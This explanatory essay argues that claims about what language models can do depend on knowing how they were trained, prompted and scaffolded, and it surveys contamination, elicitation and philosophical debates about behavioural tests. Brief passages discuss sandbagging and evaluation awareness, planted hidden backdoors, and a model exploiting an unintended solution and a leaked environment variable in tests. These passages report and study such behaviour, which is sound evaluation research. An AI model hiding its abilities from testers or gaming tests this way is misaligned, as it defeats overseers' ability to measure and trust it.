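# Why evidence about what AI systems can do depends on knowing how they were built and prompted

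## What a capability claim says and what a tester has to assume

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given, one fragment at a time, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do agents, which combine a model with tools so that it can browse the web, write software and carry out long tasks. Researchers usually test what a model can do, most often with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Regulators, buyers and developers then conclude from the score that the model can, for example, pass a bar exam, diagnose a patient or break into a computer.

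A score only records outputs. The model may have worked out a right answer, but it may also have recalled it from training, inferred it from the wording of the question, or used a shortcut the test's designers didn't intend. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the prompt was poor. Researchers disagree about how well good tests can distinguish these cases from the outside, and about how much a tester needs to know about how developers built and prompted the system.

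### How a model comes to give an answer

To train a model, developers first collect and filter text. Software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until the model predicts the text well. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The model may later reproduce anything in the text. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in what a model trained on or can look up during the test. It allows memorisation, where the model produces an answer stored during training instead of working it out. Developers can also remove material at this stage, such as documents containing dangerous knowledge.

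OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI believes that exposure to historical vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. Using the other flaw was also an unintended solution, meaning a correct result by a route the test was not meant to allow. A tester cannot detect this from the score alone and needs the transcript, the full record of a run, including the model's written reasoning and its actions where the developer keeps these.

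Fine-tuning follows pre-training and trains the model further on chosen examples or rewards. The rewards may be based on human preferences or on a program that checks whether mathematics or code is right. Developers can also teach the model answers at this stage, by training it on problems close to those in a test or on the outputs of a stronger model. They can also teach it to withhold answers. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on know-how behind biological threats, and it scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions of this kind. When the evaluators counted every refusal or evasive reply as a success, the score rose to 90.00%, so whether Astra beat the baseline depends on how refusals are interpreted.

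The company that deploys a model may place a system prompt ahead of anything the user types, and users often cannot see it. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) shows how much this can matter with an invented cooking assistant. Two test questions ask how to get french fries out of a deep fryer and a cake out of an oven. If the system prompt describes a helpful cooking instructor, both answers should be safe. If it adds that the kitchen has no utensils, the assistant may recommend using fingers for the fries. If it says there are no gloves either, the assistant may also recommend bare hands for the cake. The share of unsafe answers would rise from none to half to all, with the same model and the same questions.

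A user's prompt can contain the answer. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct but is no evidence that the model can do arithmetic. Prompts can also help in more legitimate ways, such as by including a few solved examples or asking the model to reason step by step, both of which raise scores on many tasks. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a capability through prompting, tools, computing budget or fine-tuning.

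The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Scaffolds and test environments can leak information the model isn't supposed to have. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to pick out working designs from sets of five without being told how many worked. Some interim versions of Astra inferred the number from an environment variable whose name included the phrase "single_true". Deployed systems may also include filters that block outputs before they reach the user. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the same weights, but that Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A tester with access only to Fable 5 could easily underestimate what those weights can do.

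The last ingredient is the computing budget. Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which uses computation at the time of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without such reasoning answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning system considered a pencil and a candle before reaching the right answer, a coffee bean. Published studies often don't report whether reasoning was on. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models and found that, among those on reasoning models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed this setting.

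### Capability and performance

Performance is what a system did on a particular test, with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget. Capability is what it would succeed at if someone properly set it to the task, whether or not a given test shows it. Testers observe performance but have to infer capability. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, explains the difference with mazes. A performance-oriented evaluation reports that a system solved 80% of the mazes in a set. That number is hard to use without knowing how difficult the mazes were, and it changes with harder mazes. A capability-oriented evaluation tries to measure a property of the system itself, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. This measure should stay the same when the mix of mazes changes, and it should predict how the system will do on new ones.

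Gringras and Salahshoor conclude that a capability claim is about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the tester elicited the result. For example, "GPT-4o mini, with reasoning off and no tools, did badly on these cases" may be true even if "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" is false.

Definitions of capability differ in what they hold fixed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts success across tasks, and of which more is always better. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a system's capability as the targets it can reach within given limits on work and input. It counts help supplied in the task input, which reduces the work needed, separately as assistance. Any capability claim should state the limits, because the effort to get a system "properly set to the task" has no natural stopping point. A model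 that finds an exploit in thirty hours but not in one has that capability only under the longer limit.

### What it means for a model to "try"

Harding and Sharadin explain what "can" means in claims about AI capabilities by borrowing an old idea about human ability, that a person can do something if she would succeed on trying. Their example is Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. One correct answer proves little, since he may have been lucky, and a mistake in bad light doesn't show that he lacks the skill. Even a perfect record is poor evidence if he had already seen all the vases with their labels, or if he was sorting by wear and the worn ones happened to be the fakes.

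Their definition allows for all of this. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions (prompt, sampling settings, scaffold), it reliably succeeds across many instances when it tries. They say a model is "trying" when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, which doesn't imply will or intention.

A tester can check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. With 23 + 34, a model that adds will stop answering 57 if 23 is replaced with 24, but will still answer 57 if the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". A model told to always output 57 fails the first check, and one that picks random numbers between 50 and 60 will eventually fail the second. Trying does not require success, so a model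 that always gives one less than the true sum passes both checks even though it cannot add.

The tester then discards the outputs that were not attempts and counts successes among the rest. This gives a third score for OpenAI's 60-question test. A score of 63.33% corresponds to 38 correct answers and 90.00% to 54, so the model refused or evaded about 16 questions. Without those, it got 38 of 44 attempts right, or 86%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran its own biology tests on Astra, also excludes refused questions. The method overstates a model's ability if the questions it refuses are also the hard ones, and Harding and Sharadin themselves warn that the evidence weakens as more outputs are discarded.

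On this account, training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it tries a task. When it does try, it succeeds about as often as before, so a clever prompt or a little further fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back. Solved examples in a prompt help get the model to try the right task, and step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

If refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try a task, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin point to an amendment from the philosophical literature that makes ability depend on whether some other action practically open to the model would lead it to do the task. Their behavioural test also has gaps. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second check can't be applied, and nobody knows exactly how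 much a question must be reworded before a memorised answer no longer works. If two processes produce the same outputs in every circumstance, only looking inside the model could distinguish them.

Because a capability claim only has to hold under "some set of background conditions", success in one favourable set-up is enough to establish it, but a tester who has failed with ten prompts has not ruled out success with an eleventh. OpenAI describes its capability evaluations as a "lower bound" because other prompts, more fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold might reveal greater capabilities.

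### How much one answer should change a tester's mind

Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely as not to have a certain skill. Models with the skill answer a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time, and models without it do so 10% of the time. If 100 models of each kind answered such a question, 90 of the 100 correct answers would come from skilled models. A correct answer therefore raises the tester's belief that the model has the skill from 0.50 to 0.90.

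Suppose there is also an 80% chance that a model saw the answer in training and can recall it, whether or not it is skilled. Of the 100 skilled models, 80 recall the answer and 18 of the other 20 work it out, which makes 98 correct answers. Of the 100 unskilled models, 80 recall it and 2 of the other 20 get it right, which makes 82. Skilled models therefore give 98 of the 180 correct answers, so a correct answer raises the belief that a model is skilled only to about 0.54.

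Failures can mislead for a different reason, which is that the prompt may not bring out a skill the model has. If 10 of 100 skilled models and 90 of 100 unskilled models ordinarily answer wrongly, a wrong answer lowers belief that a model is skilled to 0.10. But if the prompt brings out the skill in just 40 of the skilled models, the other 60 answer as unskilled ones would. Then 4 of the 40 fail and 54 of the 60 fail, making 58 failures in the skilled group against 90 in the unskilled group. A wrong answer now lowers belief only to about 0.39.

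| Situation | Belief after a correct answer | Belief after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| New question, good prompt | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 80% chance that the model can recall the answer | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Prompt brings out the skill in 40% of skilled models | 0.81 | 0.39 |

Testers therefore need different background knowledge to interpret successes and failures. When a model might be able to recall the answer, a success is no longer useful evidence of capability, but a failure is as informative as before, provided recall is equally likely in skilled and unskilled models. A weak prompt mainly makes failures less informative. To interpret a right answer, a tester has to know what the model saw in training and what the prompt or scaffold gave away. For a wrong answer, the tester needs to know how much effort went into elicitation and whether fine-tuning or a filter blocked an answer the model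 could have given.

Adding more questions is of limited help. If each question has an independent 80% chance of recall, it takes 13 correct answers in a row to raise the tester's belief in the capability above 0.90. If instead either the whole test leaked or none of it did, a perfect score cannot raise that belief above 0.55, however long the test is.

The calculation for failures also assumes that the skill stays hidden by accident. A model may instead be sandbagging, which means performing below its capability on a test, either as its own strategy or because somebody trained it to. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes it possible for the model to sandbag strategically. Gal compares the problem to the Volkswagen cars that switched to a low-pollution mode in the laboratory but on the road emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules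 allowed. A tester cannot treat ten failed prompts as ten independent pieces of evidence if the model is sandbagging.

### What a tester can see

A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, which is enough for Harding and Sharadin's input changes. Comparing internal processes takes white-box access, which also lets the tester inspect and alter the model's weights and internal activity. The development record is separate from both kinds of access. It is what the developer knows about training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and internal tests, and someone who has the model's weights may not know which documents it was trained on. The 80% and the 40% in the example are background facts that a developer can look up or measure more easily than an outsider can guess them.

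Little of that record is public. OpenAI describes Astra's training data only as "diverse datasets", filtered in part to reduce personal information. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives more detail. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text and lists the sources as web crawls, material from GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed data, some users' chats, text generated by other models and physical texts. Some developers disclose much more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding information, though there is also a case for giving outside auditors more than the public gets. Researchers commonly publish benchmarks on GitHub and Hugging Face, so a reader of Anthropic's summary has reason to worry about contamination but cannot tell whether a particular test was in the training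 data. The reader therefore doesn't know whether to put the chance of recall at 80%, which leaves belief at 0.54 after a correct answer, or at 8%, which leaves it at 0.84.

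## The arguments for and against judging by outputs alone

Some people think that good answers to well-chosen questions are enough evidence of ability, in a machine as in a person, regardless of what the machine read beforehand. Both this view and the best-known argument against it are much older than language models.

### The case for outputs

The classic argument for judging by outputs alone is in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator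 tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the problem by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks". People also accept that a colleague knows French or trigonometry without examining her brain or school records, and defenders of output tests see no reason to demand more of a machine.

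Turing also had an answer to the worry about memorisation. Examiners use oral examinations to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and he imagined one for a machine that had written a sonnet. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A machine that played back a recording could not keep answering such follow-up questions, so the interrogator can detect memorisation from outputs alone.

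Judging by outputs also has a practical justification, because only a system's behaviour affects its users and victims. If a model breaks into a company's network and steals its data, the company suffers the same loss whether the model devised the attack or remembered it from a published report. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) criticises output-based testing at length but accepts that outputs are enough to show that a system performs a task reliably under the test conditions. The dispute is about untested conditions, such as a network with a flaw that no report describes. Defenders of output tests propose testing on new problems to address this.

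### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect conversation wouldn't prove intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. He knew that weak programs could fool people. ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, was so convincing that its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. But Block didn't want his argument to depend on gullible judges, so he attacked a stronger view, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

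Block's counterexample starts from the fact that people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words. Suppose a huge team with unlimited time lists every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list in a machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth. The machine will respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

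This proves that behaviour doesn't determine the process behind it. Harding and Sharadin's input changes wouldn't expose the machine either, because its list contains an entry for every rewording. But Block excludes only one very simple kind of process from counting as intelligent. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He also doesn't think a system's history matters in itself, since the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident. On his account, knowing how developers built a system is useful as evidence of what goes on inside it.

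The example doesn't show that any real system is a lookup table. Block raises the problem of size himself, using figures he admits are arbitrary. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the table needs 10^1500 entries. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so even at one atom per entry there would be too few by the sixth sentence. Block replies that logical possibility is enough, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) asks how long a test such a machine could pass in the physical world, and argues that limits such as the age of the universe would prevent it from passing a proper one. This matters to Shieber's defence of behavioural tests because his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls memorisation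 the best argument against them.

Shieber's point defends tests based on open-ended conversation, where there are too many possible exchanges to store, but it doesn't defend benchmarks. A model can get full marks on a fixed list of 1,000 questions with only 1,000 stored answers, which is physically easy. Block also suggests that a modest table combined with some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored human. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) excludes such hybrids and requires the table to be exhaustive. That is a fair rule for a debate about the concept of intelligence, but people who test language models mostly have to worry about partial tables.

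The full table and the partial one also differ in capability. Block's full machine would succeed at an hour's conversation on any subject, so it has that capability even though it doesn't think. The lack of thought doesn't matter to a regulator who only wants to know what the machine can do. A partial table passes the test but fails on questions for which it has no stored answer. Stored answers therefore undermine a capability claim only when the claim covers more cases than the table does.

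### What people already know about each other

Konigsberg answers the comparison with people by arguing that nobody judges people by behaviour alone. When a woman says she is in pain, her listeners also know that she has a nervous system, that she learned the word "pain" as a child who sometimes got hurt, and that she shares their evolutionary history. These facts support the inference that she is in pain. None of them is true of a machine that produces the same words, so the inference that it is in pain has to rest entirely on its behaviour.

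The same is true of more ordinary abilities. An oral examination works because the examiner knows roughly how much a student can have read and remembered, and no student can memorize a reply to every possible question about a sonnet. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need over 50,000 years to read the text that Claude Opus 5 trained on. The model might reproduce any of that text, so an examiner would want a different test to distinguish understanding from recall.

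People also revise their judgements of each other when they learn how somebody did something. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster to move, plays that move against the second, and then plays the second's reply against the first, so the two grandmasters are really playing each other. Spectators who know only the moves think Jones is a genius until they hear about his method.

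People judging each other rely on background knowledge so widely shared that nobody bothers to state it, so the comparison with people doesn't show that outputs are enough. Turing's polite convention that everyone thinks is a good answer to someone who doubts that other minds exist, but it doesn't help an examiner find out whether a candidate saw the exam questions in advance. But the knowledge people have of each other is rough. Patients rely on surgeons without examining their brains, and a tester may sometimes need only a similarly rough fact about a model, such as that its training ended before anyone wrote the questions.

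### Whether better tests can tell processes apart

Konigsberg also argues, more generally, that because different mechanisms can produce the same output, evaluators face a structural limit that better benchmarks could not overcome.

He is right about a single output, and Block's full table shows that some doubt remains however many outputs there are. But each new output rules out every mechanism that would have produced something else. Voudouris, writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, illustrates this with a cat that the naturalist George Romanes described in 1892. The cat opened a door by jumping up, hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing against the doorpost with her hind legs. She may have understood the latch, copied people, learned by trial and error or associated the trick with a feature of that door, such as its colour. If she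 understood the latch, she should be able to open slightly different doors, whereas she would fail on a repainted door if she relied on its colour. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the door and seeing whether she can still open it, though copying is hard to test without knowing what she had seen.

Psychologists used similar experiments on some early language models. The models read a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and correctly inferred that someone who saw only the label would expect chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, the models still predicted that the person would expect chocolate. The same method can still be used to test newer models.

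Konigsberg's own evidence is of this kind. He cites a study in which researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems and the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers found this by asking more questions and marking the answers, although Konigsberg says they had to step outside the behavioural framework. He also describes a 1971 experiment that measured only behaviour. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object turned to different angles. Response times grew by about a second for every 60 degrees of rotation, which suggested that people were turning the object in their minds. Konigsberg also recommends designing benchmarks on which reasoning and memorisation would fail in different places, which is hard to reconcile with his claim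 that better benchmarks can't help.

He also interprets the mathematics result too quickly. He says that a person who understands arithmetic wouldn't be confused by an irrelevant sentence, but cites no test of people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for this habit of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. A model, like a pupil, may reason its way to a wrong answer because it assumes that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. Konigsberg's argument does succeed against the common practice of declaring that a model "reasons" on the basis of one score on one fixed benchmark. It doesn't show that a well-designed series of output tests would fail to determine whether a model reasons.

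### Tests of sentience

Such a series is hardest to design when the training text already contains the sign the tester is looking for. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews raised this as the "gaming problem" in tests of sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. Models learn from extensive human writing about what pain is like, and developers then fine-tune most models to respond as a helpful human assistant would. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) note in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* that when a model reports pain, it may be in pain or it may be reproducing a pattern.

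The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed to avoid the problem by testing only systems that developers have kept away from text about consciousness. Her test uses questions about ideas such as a mind leaving its body, which she expects a conscious being to grasp from its own experience. If a system handled these well without having read about them, imitation would be a poor explanation. The objection is that such a system would lack the vocabulary of inner life needed to understand the test, so failing it wouldn't show that the system isn't conscious. That vocabulary also appears throughout novels, letters and medical advice, and a developer who removed it all would have much less text left for teaching a model language.

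Keeling and colleagues tried to avoid relying on self-reports. They told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and win that many points, but said that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary pain, with a stated intensity from 1 to 10. When they left out the pain, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. As the stated pain increased, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ switched from mostly choosing 3 to mostly avoiding it. Researchers treat such trade-offs in animals as some evidence of feeling. But the models' training text is full of people who give up rewards to avoid pain, so the models may be imitating that text, as they may be when they report feelings. Keeling and colleagues don't present the game as a test of sentience, and they accept that the inference is weaker for models than for animals, whose nervous systems resemble ours.

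Judging by outputs alone works better for abilities than for experiences such as pain. A program that works does its job even if the model copied the style of every line, but a model could describe pain convincingly without feeling it.

### Failures that hide an ability

The doubts so far have mostly been about success, but a distinction from linguistics raises similar doubts about failure. Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands on a given occasion. Someone who gets lost in a 200-word sentence has run out of memory or patience but still knows the grammar. Competence in this sense is close to what AI testers mean by capability.

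The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Machines that match human accuracy on a task sometimes make mistakes no human would make, and critics often conclude that the machines work fundamentally differently from people. Firestone asks whether such mistakes reflect a deep difference in capacity or something superficial about the test. Suppose an image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and calls a patch of random dots a starfish. A person might call it random dots, but only because nobody made them choose from the list.

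In one of the specimen exchanges in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and gets the reply 105621 after about 30 seconds. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later explains that a machine playing his game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. A tester who concluded from the wrong answer that the machine couldn't add would be mistaken. Researchers have since built models that hide abilities, to see whether testers can recover them.

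The distinction can also excuse too much, since a model's admirers can blame any failure on the test. To defend a claim of hidden competence, they need to say what hindered the model and how it would perform without that obstacle. Block makes a related point about the claim that people could in principle keep up a conversation of any length. Stating that claim requires imagining a person with unlimited memory, a steady wish to answer sensibly and no boredom, which already takes a theory of how the mind's parts fit together. Testers can sometimes remove the suspected obstacle for a model, by allowing more time or another tool, and see whether the score rises. If no one has tried this, saying that the model has the ability is as much a guess as saying that it doesn't.

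### What sampling misses

Even the best set of questions is only a sample. Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of all inputs and a tester tries n of them, chosen at random. Each input fails to trigger the behaviour with probability 1 − p, so all n fail to trigger it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000 and the tester tries 10,000 inputs, there is about a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It takes about 30,000 inputs to bring that chance down to 5%. If users then sent the model a million inputs a day, they would run into the behaviour about 100 times daily.

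The formula assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones users will send. If the behaviour depends on a password or a date that never comes up in testing, p is zero for the tester, and no number of random inputs will help. The formula can also make testing look less effective than it is, because testers don't have to choose inputs at random. A tester who suspects what triggers the behaviour may find it in ten attempts, and that suspicion often comes from knowing something about how developers trained the model.

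Turing argued in 1950 that observing a program's outputs may not be enough to predict its behaviour. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its response to a new number. There are 10^16 such numbers, and trying them all at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a hidden behaviour that no feasible number of queries will find. The result concerns deliberate sabotage and doesn't suggest that such behaviours arise by accident, but it means that a buyer who has reason to distrust a developer can't rule out a hidden behaviour by querying the model.

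### Stating the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that developers should have to state the assumptions behind their tests. To argue that a model is safe, they write, a company typically lists the ways the model could cause harm, designs stand-in tasks for them, finds that the model fails those tasks, and concludes that it can't cause those harms. That conclusion depends on three assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about these assumptions when the concern is people misusing the model than when it is the model acting on its own.

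| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have thought of every route to harm | May be justifiable, though harder against states | Much harder, since the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the real one | Potentially justifiable, with expert knowledge | Unclear how to justify it |
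| Testers have drawn out the model's abilities | May be justifiable, if testers get better access than attackers | Unclear how to justify it |

The difference is clearest in the last row. Testers trying to rule out misuse only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could, which they can do if the developer lets them fine-tune a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. Ruling out harm by the model itself is harder, because testers have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and it may be underperforming on purpose.

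Forecasts about future models depend on seven assumptions, including that lesser abilities will appear before dangerous ones and that the gap between the two will be wide enough for testers to notice. If each assumption were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all seven held would be only 48%. They probably aren't independent, since a developer who is careless about one is likely to be careless about others, but the figure shows why Barnett and Thiergart want to examine them one by one.

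The three assumptions about existing models on their list cover failures that hide an ability, but not successes that exaggerate one. If a model passes a stand-in task because it memorised the answer, the company takes precautions it didn't need. That may be acceptable when the danger is a catastrophe. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system has more reason to worry about exaggerated ability, so it would need a different list, starting with contamination. The list is also of little use once a model passes. GPT-6 Astra solved every task in ExploitBench, so OpenAI could hardly argue that Astra is safe because it can't exploit browser flaws.

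Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They say nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for models that act on their own, so the rule would stop any developer whose case for such a model rests on what it failed to do in tests. Someone who finds that too drastic could still accept the demand for disclosure, with outside experts reviewing the reasons. One assumption about forecasts is that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including data quality and changes in training methods. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be feasible, especially if the law requires developers to report these things honestly.

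## Experiments that plant test questions in the training data

To decide how far to discount a right answer, a tester needs to know how much a model gains from having seen the question before. Researchers can measure this by training matched models, adding test questions and answers to the training data of only some of them, and comparing the scores. They can also vary how many copies they add and how early in training the copies appear. Comparing a released model's scores on leaked and unleaked questions doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, because the questions that leak most widely may also be the easiest.

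### How many copies it takes

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with between 124 million and 1.6 billion weights. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of the training data, and inserted others at random points 4, 12, 32 or 144 times each. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, the ratio popularised by the Chinchilla model.

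| Copies of each question | Accuracy, 124 million weights | Implied chance of recall | Accuracy, 1.6 billion weights | Implied chance of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | – | 52% | – |
| 4 | 48% | 10% | 68% | 32% |
| 12 | 57% | 25% | 82% | 63% |
| 32 | 81% | 67% | 92% | 83% |
| 144 | 96% | 94% | 95% | 90% |

The recall figures can be calculated from the accuracies by assuming that a model either recalls a planted answer or does as well as it would have without the leak. The larger model got 48% of unplanted questions wrong but only 32% of those planted four times, so recall prevented about a third of the errors it would otherwise have made. For questions planted 32 times, the chance of recall passes 80%, and at that level a tester learns almost nothing from a right answer.

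Even four copies of each question make up a tiny part of the training data. For a model with 774 million weights, planting 10,000 questions once adds about half a million tokens to 15.5 billion, or 0.003%. Yet planting questions four times raised that model's score on them by 15 percentage points. Larger models gain more when trained on the same amount of text. After 7 billion tokens, four copies raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20.

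### Reciting a whole solution

A faint memory may be enough to tip a model towards the right option on a multiple-choice test, but writing out a long solution from memory is harder. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, planted the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, in the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million weights. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies, from 0 to 3,162. Scores hardly changed with up to 10 copies but rose sharply at around 100. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data.

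Smaller leaks still lowered the loss, which is higher when a model gives the correct text a lower probability. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss on the test solutions with the formula L = E + C₀ × C^(−α), where C is the computing used in training and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For clean training data, E was about 3.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of 3% for each correct next token. Adding one copy of the test set to the training data brought almost every model's loss below that level. If the formula holds at all scales, no amount of training on the clean data could have lowered the loss as much as that single copy did. With 316 copies, E fell to 0.035, which corresponds to a typical probability of 97% per token.

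The gap between loss and score arises because a model must get every token right to recite a solution. A model with a 99% chance of getting each token right has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tokens and a 2% chance of getting through 400. But in the heavily contaminated models, the chance of an error at each token fell as the model got further into the solution. If it falls fast enough, the overall chance of success levels off instead of falling to zero, and the model can recite solutions of any length.

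Recitation also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but it cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of 40, to the level of models that had not been trained on the test. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, the same change removed about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it at 400 tokens. A benchmark is therefore harder to pass from memory when its solutions are long and the temperature is high.

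Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a bug in a widely used scoring program had caused it to mark about 30% of the benchmark's own reference solutions as wrong. This error was larger than the effect of many leaks.

### Whether a leak survives rewording

Developers often try to remove test questions from training data by searching for matching strings of text. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues showed that rewording or translating the questions is enough to evade this search. They trained a small model on questions changed in these ways, and its scores on the original tests rose.

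Later experiments support that result in some conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their contaminated models on the MATH problems, first reworded with the same numbers and then with the original wording but new numbers. Scores fell to between 0% and 0.04% at every dose they report for this test, up to 316 copies. The models had memorised text without learning any mathematics. But they were far too small to solve competition problems without memorised solutions. A larger model might match a reworded problem to one it has memorised and adapt the solution.

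*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested much larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, with about 7 billion and 31 billion weights. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task left one value blank and offered four candidates, only one of which made the program work. Nothing in the task revealed which one, so a model could know the right value only if it had seen a private list that matched each task's code name to its correct value.

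Instead of retraining the models from scratch, Singh trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. For each model and language, he trained one adapter on the answers to half of the tasks and a second on the answers to the other half, repeating each training record 32 times. Every task therefore had one version of the model trained on its answer and one that wasn't, so differences in task difficulty cancelled out.

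| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming the data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

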